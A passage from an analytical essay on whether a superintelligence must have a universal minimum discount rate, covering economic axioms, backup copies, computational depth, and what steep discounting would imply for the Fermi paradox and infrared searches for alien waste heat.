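If a superintelligence without rivals keeps whatever discount rate its makers gave it, Clemmensen needs to explain why no such superintelligence could have a low one. On 23 September 1996 Hanson told Clemmensen that a proof that computers have a universal minimum discount rate would be "very interesting" and "well worth publishing", but Clemmensen seemed a long way from having one.

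### What a proof would have to show

The claim is that every agent running on a computer discounts at a rate of at least m a year, where m is the same positive number for all of them. Any such agent's discount factor for a delay of T years would then be at most e^(-mT).

The claim that there is a universal minimum discount rate is stronger than the claim that every agent has a positive one. If one agent discounts at 1% a year, another at 0.1%, another at 0.01% and so on without end, all their rates are positive, but no positive number lies below all of them. A single agent's rate can also fall towards zero over time while staying positive every year.

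The size of the minimum also matters. If it were 0.1% a year, a benefit delayed by 56.2 years could still keep about 95% of its value. In the earlier example, a colony returned 10^16 times the probe's launch energy every year. With a delay of 56.2 years, the minimum would have to be about 66% a year to make the probe a bad investment.

A minimum discount rate might come from the agent's preferences, the mathematics of an infinite future, the risk of destruction or the return on computers at home.

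### A program that does not discount

A universal minimum discount rate can't be proved from preferences alone, because anyone can write a program that doesn't discount. Offered one unit of resources now or two units in a thousand years, the program chooses the two units. It is therefore a counterexample to any theorem that all computers must have preferences with some minimum discount rate.

The idea of such a program is familiar. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) calls the plain sum of an agent's rewards the simplest reasonable measure of its performance. Bostrom's 1996 reply to Clemmensen described a similar agent, which maximised valuable computations. Bostrom also wondered whether all superintelligences might share the human bias towards the near future and be "irrational" in the same way. They might, but the bias would come from how their makers built them,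 and a single machine without it would refute the universal claim.

In a finite world, a goal without discounting still ranks the agent's plans, so Clemmensen could not show that it is incoherent by arguing that it fails to rank them. If a superintelligence turned the whole mass of the Sun into energy and used it to erase bits at room temperature, it could erase about 6 × 10^67 of them. Colonies would raise the total, but it would remain finite as long as the agent could reach only a finite amount of matter and use it for a finite time. The agent could then compare any two plans by adding up the computations in each.

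Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, treat a limited lifetime as a discount function that gives full weight to every time step in the lifetime and none to later steps. An agent with these weights never changes its mind about a plan, but its designers must know its lifetime in advance.

The difficulty returns if the agent thinks it might last forever. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-billion chance to computing without end. Every plan that preserves this chance then has an infinite expected total, so the agent can no longer compare these plans by their totals.

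### Endless futures

An agent that doesn't discount at all can do badly if its future is endless. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward in any year it likes. In year k the reward is (k - 1)/k units, so it is half a unit in year 2, nine tenths in year 10, and always less than one. If the agent doesn't discount and has a thousand years to live, it waits until the last year. If it expects to live for ever, it can always do better by waiting another year, so it never collects anything. A superintelligence might likewise be too patient ever to leave home if its probes improved slightly every year and it cared only about the quality of the one it finally launched.

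Any positive discount rate, however low, solves the problem. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the agent collects 0.8 units in year 5. With a discount rate of 0.0001% a year, it waits until about year 1,000.

The economist Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, turned a similar thought into a theorem. He considered a planner who ranks programmes of consumption that never end, and he made five assumptions about the ranking:

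- **Continuity:** a slight change in a programme never changes its value drastically.
- **Sensitivity:** what happens in the first year can make a difference.
- **Stationarity:** if the planner puts the same extra year in front of two programmes, their ranking stays the same.
- **No complementarity:** the ranking of outcomes in one period doesn't depend on what happens in the others.
- **Limits:** there is a best programme and a worst one.

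Koopmans proved that these assumptions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. The reason is easiest to see when the value of a programme is a sum over years. Suppose that a good year instead of a bad one adds one unit of value. If all years counted equally, n good years would add n units, and n could be as large as anyone liked. But the gap between the best programme and the worst is a fixed number, so the contributions of later years have to shrink. Stationarity makes each year's weight the same fraction β of the weight before it, and the total is then

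1 + β + β² + β³ + ... = 1/(1 - β)

The total is finite only if β is below one. It is 20 when β is 0.95 and a million when β is 0.999999, and the assumptions allow both values. Every agent that accepts the assumptions therefore has a positive discount rate, but the assumptions don't set a common minimum rate for all such agents.

An agent can also reject the assumptions. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains sensitivity partly as an ethical requirement that stops the planner from starving the first generation to death for a tiny gain in every later one. A machine might not care about that. The same page calls stationarity the most debatable of the five assumptions, and people often violate it. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

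According to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, work by Koopmans and his colleagues shows that no utility function defined over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy their other assumptions. An agent with finite resources can easily avoid this problem because it never has to rank all possible paths.

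Other theorems don't need stationarity. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined how much impatience follows from several different sets of assumptions. His best-known result is that no complete ranking of endless streams can have all of these properties:

- Swapping what happens in two of the years makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- A stream that is better in one year and no worse in any other is better overall.
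- Tiny changes, even if they affect every year at once, can't reverse a clear preference.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that the first two properties already conflict if the agent has to give every stream a number, with better streams getting higher numbers. They described an uncountable family of pairs of streams, meaning that even an infinite list couldn't include every pair. Each pair would need a gap on the number line that doesn't overlap any other pair's gap, but the line has room for only countably many such gaps.

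Basu and Mitra's proof does not apply to an agent that ranks only the plans it could write down, so it is not the theorem Clemmensen wanted, even though computers usually compare plans by giving them numbers. A program can consider only plans that it can describe in a finite string of symbols. There are only countably many of those, and any complete ranking of countably many plans can be represented by giving each plan a real number.

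Luc Lauwers and William Zame later came closer to showing a limit on computers. They found that complete rankings with the first two properties exist, but that nobody can construct one explicitly for all endless streams. A programmer who wants to treat all years alike therefore has to leave some pairs of streams unranked. One such rule ranks a plan above another if its running total stays ahead from some year onwards. The rule can't compare two plans that keep overtaking each other, but it does favour launching the probe in the earlier example, whose returns soon exceed the launch cost and stay ahead if growth at home has stopped.

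Even where these theorems force an agent to treat some years unequally, they don't say by how much.

### A rate that falls towards zero

An immortal agent can assign finite total values to its plans without using a constant discount rate. Suppose it gives year t a weight of 1/t². The weights add up to about 1.64, so any plan with a limited yearly output has a finite total value. The yearly discount rate is roughly 2/t, so it shrinks as the agent gets older.

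| Agent's age (years) | Discount rate for the next year | Value kept after 56.2 years | Value kept after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139% | 0.0003 | 10^(-8) |
| 10 | 19% | 0.02 | 10^(-6) |
| 100 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| 1 million | 0.0002% | 0.9999 | 0.98 |

At a constant discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit 10,000 years away would keep only about 10^(-87) of its value. An agent with 1/t² weights would value that benefit far more, even at one year old, when it discounts the next year at 139%.

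*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an agent's effective horizon as the span of future time that contains all but a chosen share of its remaining weight. With a constant discount factor of 0.95 a year, half the weight always lies within the next 14 years. Hutter shows that with weights close to 1/t², the horizon equals the agent's age, so an agent that has existed for a million years has half its remaining weight more than a million years ahead. He thinks this has some appeal, because people also seem not to plan for many more years than they have lived. With another of his choices of weights, the horizon grows with the square of the agent's age.

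A changing discount rate can lead an agent to abandon its plans, for example by cancelling a launch as the date approaches. Lattimore and Hutter showed that an agent keeps its plans in every possible environment if, and only if, the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as it ages. Only a constant rate meets this condition if the weights depend solely on how far off a benefit is, but any set of weights meets it if each weight is tied to a particular date.

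For example, suppose a superintelligence can have either 100 units in year 1,000 or 130 units in year 1,100. If the weight on year t is fixed at 1/t², the later payoff is worth about 107 units in year 1,000, so the agent prefers it, whether it compares the two in year 1 or in year 999. Now suppose the weight is 1/(1 + delay)², with the delay measured from the current year. At the start, the agent still prefers the later payoff. But when year 1,000 arrives, the 100-year delay divides the value of the 130 units by about 10,000, so the agent takes the 100 units.

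Such reversals can also keep an agent from ever acting. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent looks only two steps ahead, and the reward for stopping rises a little at each step. The agent always plans to stop on the next step, so it never stops. But Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights change only slightly loses little by its own original standard, so a computer that has to round the numbers it stores can still use a falling rate.

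If two superintelligences built a thousand years apart attach weights to dates by counting from their own first years, they will disagree about how much the same date matters. A superintelligence that restarted its count after every upgrade would always be as impatient as it was when new. But neither case is a reason to think an agent couldn't use these weights and never restart its count.

The weights have to fall faster if the agent's resources keep growing. If a civilisation expands at a constant speed, its yearly output grows in proportion to t³. Weights of 1/t² would then give an infinite total, while weights of 1/t⁵ would give a finite one. With weights of 1/t⁵, the discount rate is about 5/t instead of 2/t, and it still falls towards zero. An immortal agent can therefore have preferences that are stable over time and complete enough for its purposes without a positive minimum discount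 rate.

### Risk and backup copies

Risk looks like a more promising source of a minimum rate, because nothing is certain to last and a constant yearly chance of destruction works like a discount rate. If the laws of physics meant that every computer had at least some fixed chance of being destroyed each year, that would limit how patient any agent running on one could be.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, accept that no technology can remove every risk to a single object, since even a random quantum fluctuation would destroy it given long enough. They propose making copies in different places. If each of N copies has an independent chance µ of being destroyed in a year, and the agent quickly replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is µ^N.

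Suppose µ is 1%, and there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that destroys every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them separately in a year | Total yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0101% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 10^(-10) | 0.0001% | 0.999 |

With three copies, the shared disaster makes up half of the remaining risk, and with four or more, almost all of it. If there were no shared risk, the agent could make the discount rate as low as it liked by adding more copies.

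The agent wouldn't need many copies. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that it has some chance of surviving for ever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose it starts with two copies and adds one each time its age in years reaches another power of ten, so that it has five copies after a thousand years and 11 after a billion. If each copy still has a 1% yearly chance of destruction, the chance that the agent is ever wiped out is only about 0.1%. An expanding civilisation would have room for far more copies.

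Replacing a copy around another star takes longer than Sandberg and Armstrong assume. If it took 50 years, each copy would have a 39% chance of being destroyed before its replacement arrived. Ten copies would then have about one chance in 11,000 of all being destroyed in the same 50 years, which is less than one in 500,000 per year. Slow replacement raises the number of copies needed, but it doesn't create a minimum discount rate.

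Risks shared by all copies could create a minimum discount rate, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to dominate in practice. The system that detects and replaces lost copies might itself fail, although the agent could keep several independent versions of it. Matter might eventually become too unstable to store information anywhere, in which case no number of copies would help. Partial dependence is less serious. For example, if half the copies always met the same fate and the others remained independent, the agent would need only about twice as many.

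Copies around other stars would reduce the shared risk, so that risk would tend to motivate the journeys that Clemmensen thought a superintelligence would refuse to make.

Physics might one day supply a minimum discount rate. Protons might decay, for example, but searches for the most likely kinds of decay have ruled out average lifetimes shorter than about 10^34 years. The resulting minimum would be about 10^(-34) a year or less, far too low to affect a decision about any journey within the Galaxy.

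### When the risk is uncertain

Nobody knows how large the shared risks are. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed that when the return on capital is uncertain, the most distant dates should be discounted at the lowest plausible rate. The same is true when the uncertainty is about shared risks.

Suppose a superintelligence's only reason to discount is a shared risk. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.01% a year.

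| Delay | Value kept if the risk is 1% | Value kept if the risk is 0.01% | Expected value kept | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.61 | 0.995 | 0.65 | 0.88% |
| 500 years | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00005 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 years | 4 × 10^(-44) | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.03% |

For a journey of 50 years, the higher risk determines most of the result, because the superintelligence thinks that risk is much more likely to be the true one. After 1,000 years the higher risk hardly matters, because a superintelligence that still exists then almost certainly lives in the safer kind of world, so nearly all the expected value comes from that world.

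Christian Gollier objected to Weitzman's result in 2004, arguing that averaging the future values of an investment, instead of its present values, makes the highest possible rate govern the far future. Most participants in the debate that followed still accept something close to Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why and under what conditions it holds. Gollier's objection doesn't affect the example, because the expected value there depends only on the chance that the benefit survives.

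An agent like this one will not discount distant dates steeply if it sees even a small chance that the shared risk is negligible. If that chance is one in a million, it will never value a distant benefit at less than a millionth of its size. If a colony returned 10^16 times its launch energy each year, each year's output would then be worth at least ten billion times that energy, at any distance. So a universal minimum based on risk would require every agent to be certain that the shared risk exceeds some fixed level. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that about all possible agents.

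### Growth without end

An argument from opportunity cost avoids the counterexample of the program that doesn't discount. If a unit of computing at home always grew by at least g a year, even that program, if it wanted more computing, would refuse any investment that returned less than g. If this were true in every star system forever, g would be a universal minimum discount rate for agents that want more resources.

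Growth that never slowed would also set a positive minimum discount rate for any agent that needed the total value of its future to be finite. Suppose an agent's output grows by 2% a year forever, and the agent discounts at 1%. Each century is then worth more to it than the one before, so the total is infinite. The total is finite only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate.

Physics rules out growth of this kind. Once computers reach their physical limits, growth can come only from expansion. After t years of expansion, the yearly growth rate is at most about 3/t, which eventually falls below any proposed minimum.

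### Computational depth

Clemmensen claimed that a computer made from the probe's mass could produce the information before a colony could return it, which is not quite an argument about growth. Hanson told him that it wasn't clear whether there is a maximum computational "depth", which Hanson defined as the number of computing cycles divided by the combined length of the input and output.

A maximum depth would have helped Clemmensen a good deal. Suppose no question needed more than a billion steps for each bit of input and output. A computer that performed 10^15 steps a second could then answer any question with a billion bits of input and output in at most 17 minutes. If it had the input, it would never need to wait decades for someone else's answer to such a question.

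Eugene Leitl, replying to Hanson's message to Clemmensen, took the remark to be about complexity theory, though he wasn't sure. He pointed out that every clearly defined task requires a minimum amount of computation. To sort N numbers, for instance, a computer must read each one at least once. But Clemmensen needed a maximum that held for all tasks, which a separate minimum for each task doesn't provide.

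There is no maximum amount of computing time beyond which more time stops making new problems solvable. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems that it can't solve with less, and its proof constructs such a problem.

1. Choose a time limit, such as n² steps for an input of n bits.
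2. Write a program D that takes the text of another program as its input.
3. D runs the other program on that program's own text. If it gets a yes or no within the time limit, it gives the opposite answer.
4. Now take any program that always answers within the limit. D disagrees with it about at least one input, namely that program's own text, so the program can't solve the same problem as D.

D needs somewhat more than n² steps, because imitating another program takes extra work. The full proof pads the text so that D has time to finish the imitation. The same construction works for a limit of n³, 2^n or any other ordinary formula. Since the answer is always a single bit, the number of cycles per bit of input and output can grow without limit.

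Leitl mentioned NP-complete problems as cases where a minimum amount of computation may be very hard to prove. Their solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to find them. The time hierarchy theorem holds however hard these problems turn out to be, because its proof constructs a difficult problem of its own.

The theorem applies only to a program that must answer correctly for every input, and a particular input may have a shortcut. The problem it constructs is also artificial, and a superintelligence might have no interest in it. But nobody can use a general limit on depth to show that a superintelligence will always finish its questions at home before a colony reports.

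Computational depth doesn't always favour a colony either. Suppose a calculation needs 10^27 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A computer that performs 10^15 steps a second would take about 32,000 years, and a second computer at another star would not speed it up. Yet a superintelligence would need to be very patient to begin the calculation, because at a discount rate of 1% a year, the answer would have only about 10^(-138) of its full value at the start. An agent too impatient to wait for a probe would therefore also have to give up the deepest problems it could solve at home.

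### A minimum that could be proved

A weaker claim than Hanson's is easy to prove. Suppose that these conditions hold throughout a delay of T years:

- The agent can keep a unit of resources at home, where it grows by at least g a year.
- What the probe returns is no more useful to the agent than the same amount of resources at home.
- The agent prefers more resources to fewer at the end of the delay.

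Then it should reject any probe that returns less than e^(gT) units in year T for each unit it uses, because a unit kept at home would grow to at least that much by then. Its discount rate for investments is therefore at least g over that period. The proof assumes nothing about patience or speed of thought, and it isn't specific to computers.

Risk sets another minimum discount rate, but only under certain conditions. If an agent is certain that a shared risk of at least h a year threatens everything it values, and it doesn't prefer late benefits to early ones, then a unit in T years is worth at most e^(-hT) units to it now. When the conditions for both minimums hold, an investment has to beat both the home return g and immediate use, so the minimum is the higher of g and h.

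g could be high while industry at home is growing fast. But an economy that starts from humanity's present energy use would need the Sun's whole output after 44 doublings, so its growth can average at most 55% a year over 56.2 years. That is less than the 66% needed to make the probe with a yearly return of 10^16 a bad investment, but it could be enough to rule out a probe with a yearly return of only a million, which breaks even at about 27%.

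After the home system stops growing, g falls to zero and the minimum discount rate equals the shared risk. If that risk is one in a million a year, the minimum is 0.0001% a year. At that rate a benefit keeps 37% of its value after a million years, roughly the time a probe would need to cross the Galaxy at a tenth of light speed.

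## Would steep discounting explain why no alien civilisation is visible?

The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and probes moving at a tenth of light speed could cross it in about a million years. A civilisation that arose long before ours would have had plenty of time to settle the Galaxy, yet astronomers have found no sign of one, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

The 1996 debate started from Tim Robbins's question of why no superintelligence had already consumed every star. Clemmensen answered that each one might stop after using up its own system. The next day he offered this as a possible flaw in Hanson's argument about the Great Filter. Hanson thought that if the hardest step still lies ahead of humanity, people should fear for their future. But if superintelligences prefer to stay in their own systems, an apparently empty universe could hold many flourishing civilisations.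 In the message that Clemmensen quoted on 25 September, Bostrom wrote that even an unproven suggestion about where the filter lies would be "very helpful".

### How rare must the exceptions be?

Hanson counts about 10^21 stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see. As far as anyone can tell, none has produced a civilisation that spread visibly. The chance that a star system goes through every step from dead matter to visible expansion must therefore be about one in 10^21 or less.

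A change of interests that affects most civilisations explains very little of why none is visible. On 27 September 1996 Hanson wrote that even if only one star system in ten cared about seeing the distant universe up close, "a ten to the twenty filter" would remain. The loss of interest in the other nine accounts for only one of the 21 factors of ten to be explained.

Hanson expects most of the filter to lie in the evolution of life and intelligence. He suggests about eleven hard steps, from having a suitable planet to avoiding self-destruction. If a star had on average a 1% chance of passing each step, only one in 10^22 would pass them all. In that case there may be no other civilisations within sight, and we would not need steep discounting to explain why we see none.

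If superintelligences are common, steep discounting can explain why no alien civilisation is visible only if it keeps almost all of them from ever expanding. Suppose there are n of them, each with the same independent chance q of ever starting an expansion. The chance that none does is about e^(-nq), which is one half when q is about 0.69/n.

| How often superintelligences arise | Number in the visible universe | Chance of leaving (q) that gives even odds of an empty sky |
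|---|---|---|
| Around one star in 100,000 | 10^16 | 7 × 10^(-17) |
| Around one star in a billion | 10^12 | 7 × 10^(-13) |
| Once per galaxy of 100 billion stars | 10^10 | 7 × 10^(-11) |
| Around one star in 10^20 | 10 | 7% |

The table slightly overstates the difficulty for Clemmensen, because light from a recent expansion in a distant galaxy would not have reached us yet. But even if we count only the Milky Way, and it had a million superintelligences, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of ever leaving home. An ordinary tendency to stay at home can explain why we see no civilisations only if superintelligences are extremely rare, and in that case their rarity already explains nearly all of it.

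Hanson had the same complaint about older explanations. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose interest in territory and aggression. Hanson replied that this would have to happen with "very high reliability", and that Sagan and Newman gave no reason to expect that.

### The same conclusion everywhere

Clemmensen's explanation was that there might be only one superintelligence per system, and that all of them might have reached "the same super-logical conclusion" that star travel is uneconomical. The table would not apply in that case, because it treats every decision as independent, and these superintelligences would all be reaching the same answer by the same reasoning.

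Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 1% chance that every superintelligence has the same decisive reason to stay at home, a 20% chance that no other civilisation exists within sight, and a 79% chance that expanding civilisations are visible. Finding the sky empty rules out the third possibility, which raises the chance of a universal reason to about 5% and the chance that nobody is there to about 95%. The empty sky is therefore evidence for Clemmensen's idea, but it supports any other explanation for it just as strongly.

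In *financial returns of interstellar*, a post on Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman (2018) gives a low starting probability to the idea that steep discounting explains why no alien civilisation is visible. He writes that it "depends on extreme convergence across civilizations", and doesn't find it very plausible as a major factor. He recommends an analysis by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which found that humanity has a substantial chance of being alone anyway, given how little people know about the origins of life and intelligence.

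The opportunity cost that young superintelligences might all share ends much too soon to explain why no alien civilisation is visible. It lasts only until growth at home stops, which takes about 1,350 years even at 2.3% growth a year. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (Ćirković and Bradbury, 2005) cites an estimate that Earth-like planets are on average 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. A delay of 1,350 years is negligible compared with a head start of that length.

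Clemmensen's argument requires superintelligences to stay impatient for billions of years after growth at home has stopped. That impatience would have to come from their own preferences or from a risk they could never reduce. Clemmensen relied on the speed of their thinking, but that works only if all of them discount by subjective time, since a single exception could colonise the Galaxy.

### Moving to the cold

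Ćirković and Bradbury explain the silence without steep discounting. They expect advanced civilisations to become machines that care above all about processing information. Such machines would prefer the cold, since a computer at 10 kelvin (ten degrees above absolute zero) needs only a thirtieth as much energy to erase a bit as one at room temperature. Solid objects are colder further out in the Galaxy because there is less starlight to warm them. Far enough from the centre, the number of bits a computer can process per unit of energy rises with the square root of the distance, so moving four times as far out doubles it.

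Ćirković and Bradbury therefore predict that these civilisations will migrate towards the rim of the Galaxy and stop where the extra cold no longer makes up for the scarcity of matter. They also expect each civilisation to stay compact, because communication delays would slow down a scattered mind. Such a civilisation would be hard to see because it would waste little energy and most searches have looked elsewhere.

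A civilisation moving to the outer disc would also have to be very patient. The outer disc is more than 20,000 light years from the Sun's orbit, so the trip would take over 200,000 years at a tenth of light speed. At a discount rate of only 0.01% a year, a benefit delayed that long would keep about a billionth of its value. Ćirković and Bradbury also need advanced civilisations to converge on the same goal, since one that cared about something other than efficient computing could settle the warm parts of the Galaxy. They call the assumption that advanced civilisations maximise efficiency their most controversial.

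### Waiting for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis, named after the sleep of some animals through hot or dry seasons, assumes even more patience. Sandberg and colleagues propose that early civilisations have already spread over large regions and are now mostly inactive, waiting for the universe to cool. The background radiation that fills space will reach its lowest useful temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. They calculate that the Earth's mass could then power more computing than the observable universe could today.

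The gain is a factor of about 10^30, so an agent that discounts by calendar time should wait for it only if its rate is below about 5 × 10^(-9)% a year. An agent that discounts by subjective time could have a higher rate and still wait, because it could sleep through the delay. Clemmensen's argument needs steep discounting. In the earlier example of a probe that returned nothing for 50 years, the rate had to exceed 74% a year to keep the probe at home, which is about 15 billion times the calendar-time limit for waiting. Sandberg and colleagues suspect that only patient civilisations operate on the largest scales, because impatient ones never start such long projects.

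They also answer Hanson's arithmetic. They accept that one unusual civilisation could undermine any explanation that relies on everyone making the same choice, but think the first civilisation to spread could enforce conformity. It might leave machines on guard to stop latecomers from launching self-replicating probes, and we might live inside its territory. Clemmensen can't use this answer, because a superintelligence that never sends out probes has no guards around other stars.

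A sleeping civilisation would still want to protect its fuel. Very heavy stars collapse into black holes, which lock matter away, so it might prevent such stars from forming. Sandberg and colleagues therefore predict that astronomers should find natural processes of this kind strongly suppressed, with fewer hot blue stars than expected, for example. Ordinary starlight wastes little fuel, because a star like the Sun radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass in its lifetime.

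Bennett and colleagues see no gain from sleeping while nearby matter can still absorb a computer's waste entropy, and they find an extra reason to expand. Once a civilisation's stores had all reached the same temperature, it could trap some of the colder background radiation in a large container and run a heat engine between the stores and the radiation. The waste entropy would stay in the container instead of escaping into space, so the civilisation would lose nothing it could have gained by waiting. It could repeat this as long as it found more matter to build containers, even matter that was otherwise useless. If Bennett and colleagues are right, patient aliens should already be taking control of all the matter they can reach, so patience makes the silence harder to explain. The researchers suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that dark matter might be matter a civilisation has stored.

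### Having enough

A civilisation might also stay at home because it already has enough, whatever its discount rate. Each increase in its wealth may benefit it less than the one before, until it has no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. Competition needn't push it outwards if evolution increasingly rewards cooperation as societies become richer and safer. AIs that evolve would face the same evolutionary pressure as living things, so they might inherit this restraint even if they replaced the societies that built them.

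We might expect AIs to replace their makers because AIs would be fitter. This creates a difficulty, because fitness in evolution means leaving more successors, and an AI that spread to a million stars would have room for far more of them than one that stayed at home. Cooperation between neighbours doesn't remove that advantage, since nobody has to fight for an empty star.

Diminishing returns also mean that an agent gives up less value when it launches a probe. In the earlier example of an agent with 100 times the mass at which its returns level off, another solar system was still worth about 4 × 10^21 times as much as the probe's material. Such an agent would need another reason to stay at home, such as a fear of creating rivals, and every civilisation would have to share that reason for it to explain why none is visible.

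### Looking for waste heat

Clemmensen's superintelligence should be easier to see than most of these civilisations, because it uses everything in its home system. Computers that run on a star's whole output must eventually release all of that energy as heat. At room temperature, this heat is brightest at an infrared wavelength of about 10 micrometres, but at 10 kelvin it is brightest at about 290 micrometres, far beyond the range of the surveys astronomers usually search.

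| Explanation | Attitude to delay | What astronomers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | Very impatient | Isolated stars with nearly all their light turned into heat |
| Migration to the cold | Patient | Compact, cold computers near the rims of galaxies |
| Sleep until the universe cools | Extremely patient | Little waste heat, but fewer heavy stars than expected |
| Having enough | Any | Modest energy use around home stars |
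| Life or intelligence is rare | Any | Natural stars and galaxies |

Whole galaxies are the best place to look for civilisations that spread. The latest part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, from August 2026, examined 129 nearby galaxies and found no convincing evidence of alien waste heat in any of them. In quiet galaxies without a bright active nucleus, any collectors warmer than about 100 kelvin typically capture less than 0.3% of the starlight.

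A search that finds nothing can still put an upper limit on how common something is. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the standard rule that if astronomers find no examples among N objects, and would have recognised any that were there, the true share is below 3/N with 95% confidence. For 129 galaxies, the limit is 2.3%. The Ĝ search allowed for cases it would have missed, and its own limit is that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors that capture a quarter of their starlight.

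These results are evidence against galaxy-wide expansion but hardly affect Clemmensen's argument. In a galaxy of 100 billion similar stars, 300 million superintelligences could each use all the light of one star and together take only 0.3% of the galaxy's light. Astronomers would have to examine stars one at a time to find them.

Project Hephaistos, a search based mainly at Uppsala University, has done this for about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. In 2024 it reported seven small red stars with more infrared light than expected. If collectors caused the excess, they would be capturing about 7% to 17% of each star's output. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these seven and three similar stars, which looked like ordinary mature red dwarfs. They found no clear explanation for the excess, except in two stars that the James Webb Space Telescope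 had observed.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that the Webb observations show a distant, dusty galaxy almost exactly behind each of the two stars, about one arcsecond away on the sky. The older infrared satellite WISE blurs together objects less than about six arcseconds apart, so it had added the galaxy's light to the star's. The original search included an estimate that such coincidences were rare, but the estimate covered only the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter.

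The other candidates may well have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven by chance. Zackrisson and colleagues are more cautious because the known galaxies of this kind are too rare, but they think fainter ones could be numerous enough.

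Clemmensen's superintelligence would capture nearly all of its star's light, so none of the seven would fit his scenario well even if the excess were artificial. If the Milky Way contained a million such superintelligences, one star in 100,000 would have one, and a typical sample of five million stars should include about 50. If the search would have recognised every one, finding none would limit the total to about 60,000 in the Galaxy.

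However, the search could have missed some. Its sample contains only stars that the Gaia telescope could see in visible light, so it excludes any completely enclosed star. An infrared search would also miss a superintelligence that had turned itself into a neutron star, as Clemmensen imagined. A sphere with a radius of ten kilometres would need a surface temperature of about 1.5 million degrees to radiate as much power as the Sun. It would shine mainly in X-rays, and astronomers might mistake it for a natural neutron star.

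A single fully used star with untouched neighbours would be much better evidence for Clemmensen's view than an empty sky, because the civilisation there would have had the resources to spread and apparently chosen not to. It might be about to spread, but we would be unlikely to catch it at that stage. If civilisations usually began to spread within a thousand years of making full use of their star, and kept using it for a billion years, astronomers would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of observing any given one before it spread.

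## What would a steep discount rate change about the settlement of space?

Suppose a superintelligence discounts the future steeply, perhaps because its makers fixed a discount factor for each step and never corrected it. Suppose also that growth at home has stopped and that the agent wants as much computing as possible, anywhere. Its only reason to prefer early benefits to late ones is then its constant discount rate, ρ. That rate determines how much of a settled galaxy the agent cares about, but has much less effect on how much its colonies end up settling.

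### How far does the agent's concern reach?

If the agent's territory grows in proportion to t³, the computing done in year t has a present value proportional to t³e^(-ρt). Adding up all the years gives

∫ t³ e^(-ρt) dt = 6/ρ⁴

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Because of the fourth power, an agent with a tenth of the discount rate values the same expansion 10,000 times as much.

After t years, the territory grows at a rate of 3/t. The present value of each year rises while that rate exceeds the discount rate ρ, so it peaks at t = 3/ρ. About 83% of the total value lies between years 1/ρ and 6/ρ, and 99% comes before year 10/ρ. If the expansion moves at speed v, the agent cares about resources out to roughly 3v/ρ light years from home.

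| Discount rate | Year with the most weight | Reach at light speed | Reach at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 30,000 light years | 3,000 light years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

With a discount rate of 1% a year and travel at light speed, the reach is 300 light years. A sphere of that radius holds about 270,000 target systems by Ivliev's count, compared with roughly 100 billion stars in the Galaxy. At 100% a year, the reach is less than the distance to the nearest star. The formula treats stars as evenly spread, so it is unreliable at both ends of the table. There are no stars within 3 light years of the Sun, and beyond about a thousand light years the Galaxy's flatness slows growth in the number of stars within reach towards t², which moves the peak to 2/ρ.

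In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) did a similar calculation for a flat galaxy. He assumed that people expand from its centre at light speed and discount at about 7% a year, the rate at which an investment doubles in ten years. He concluded that anyone who maximises discounted utility "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet".

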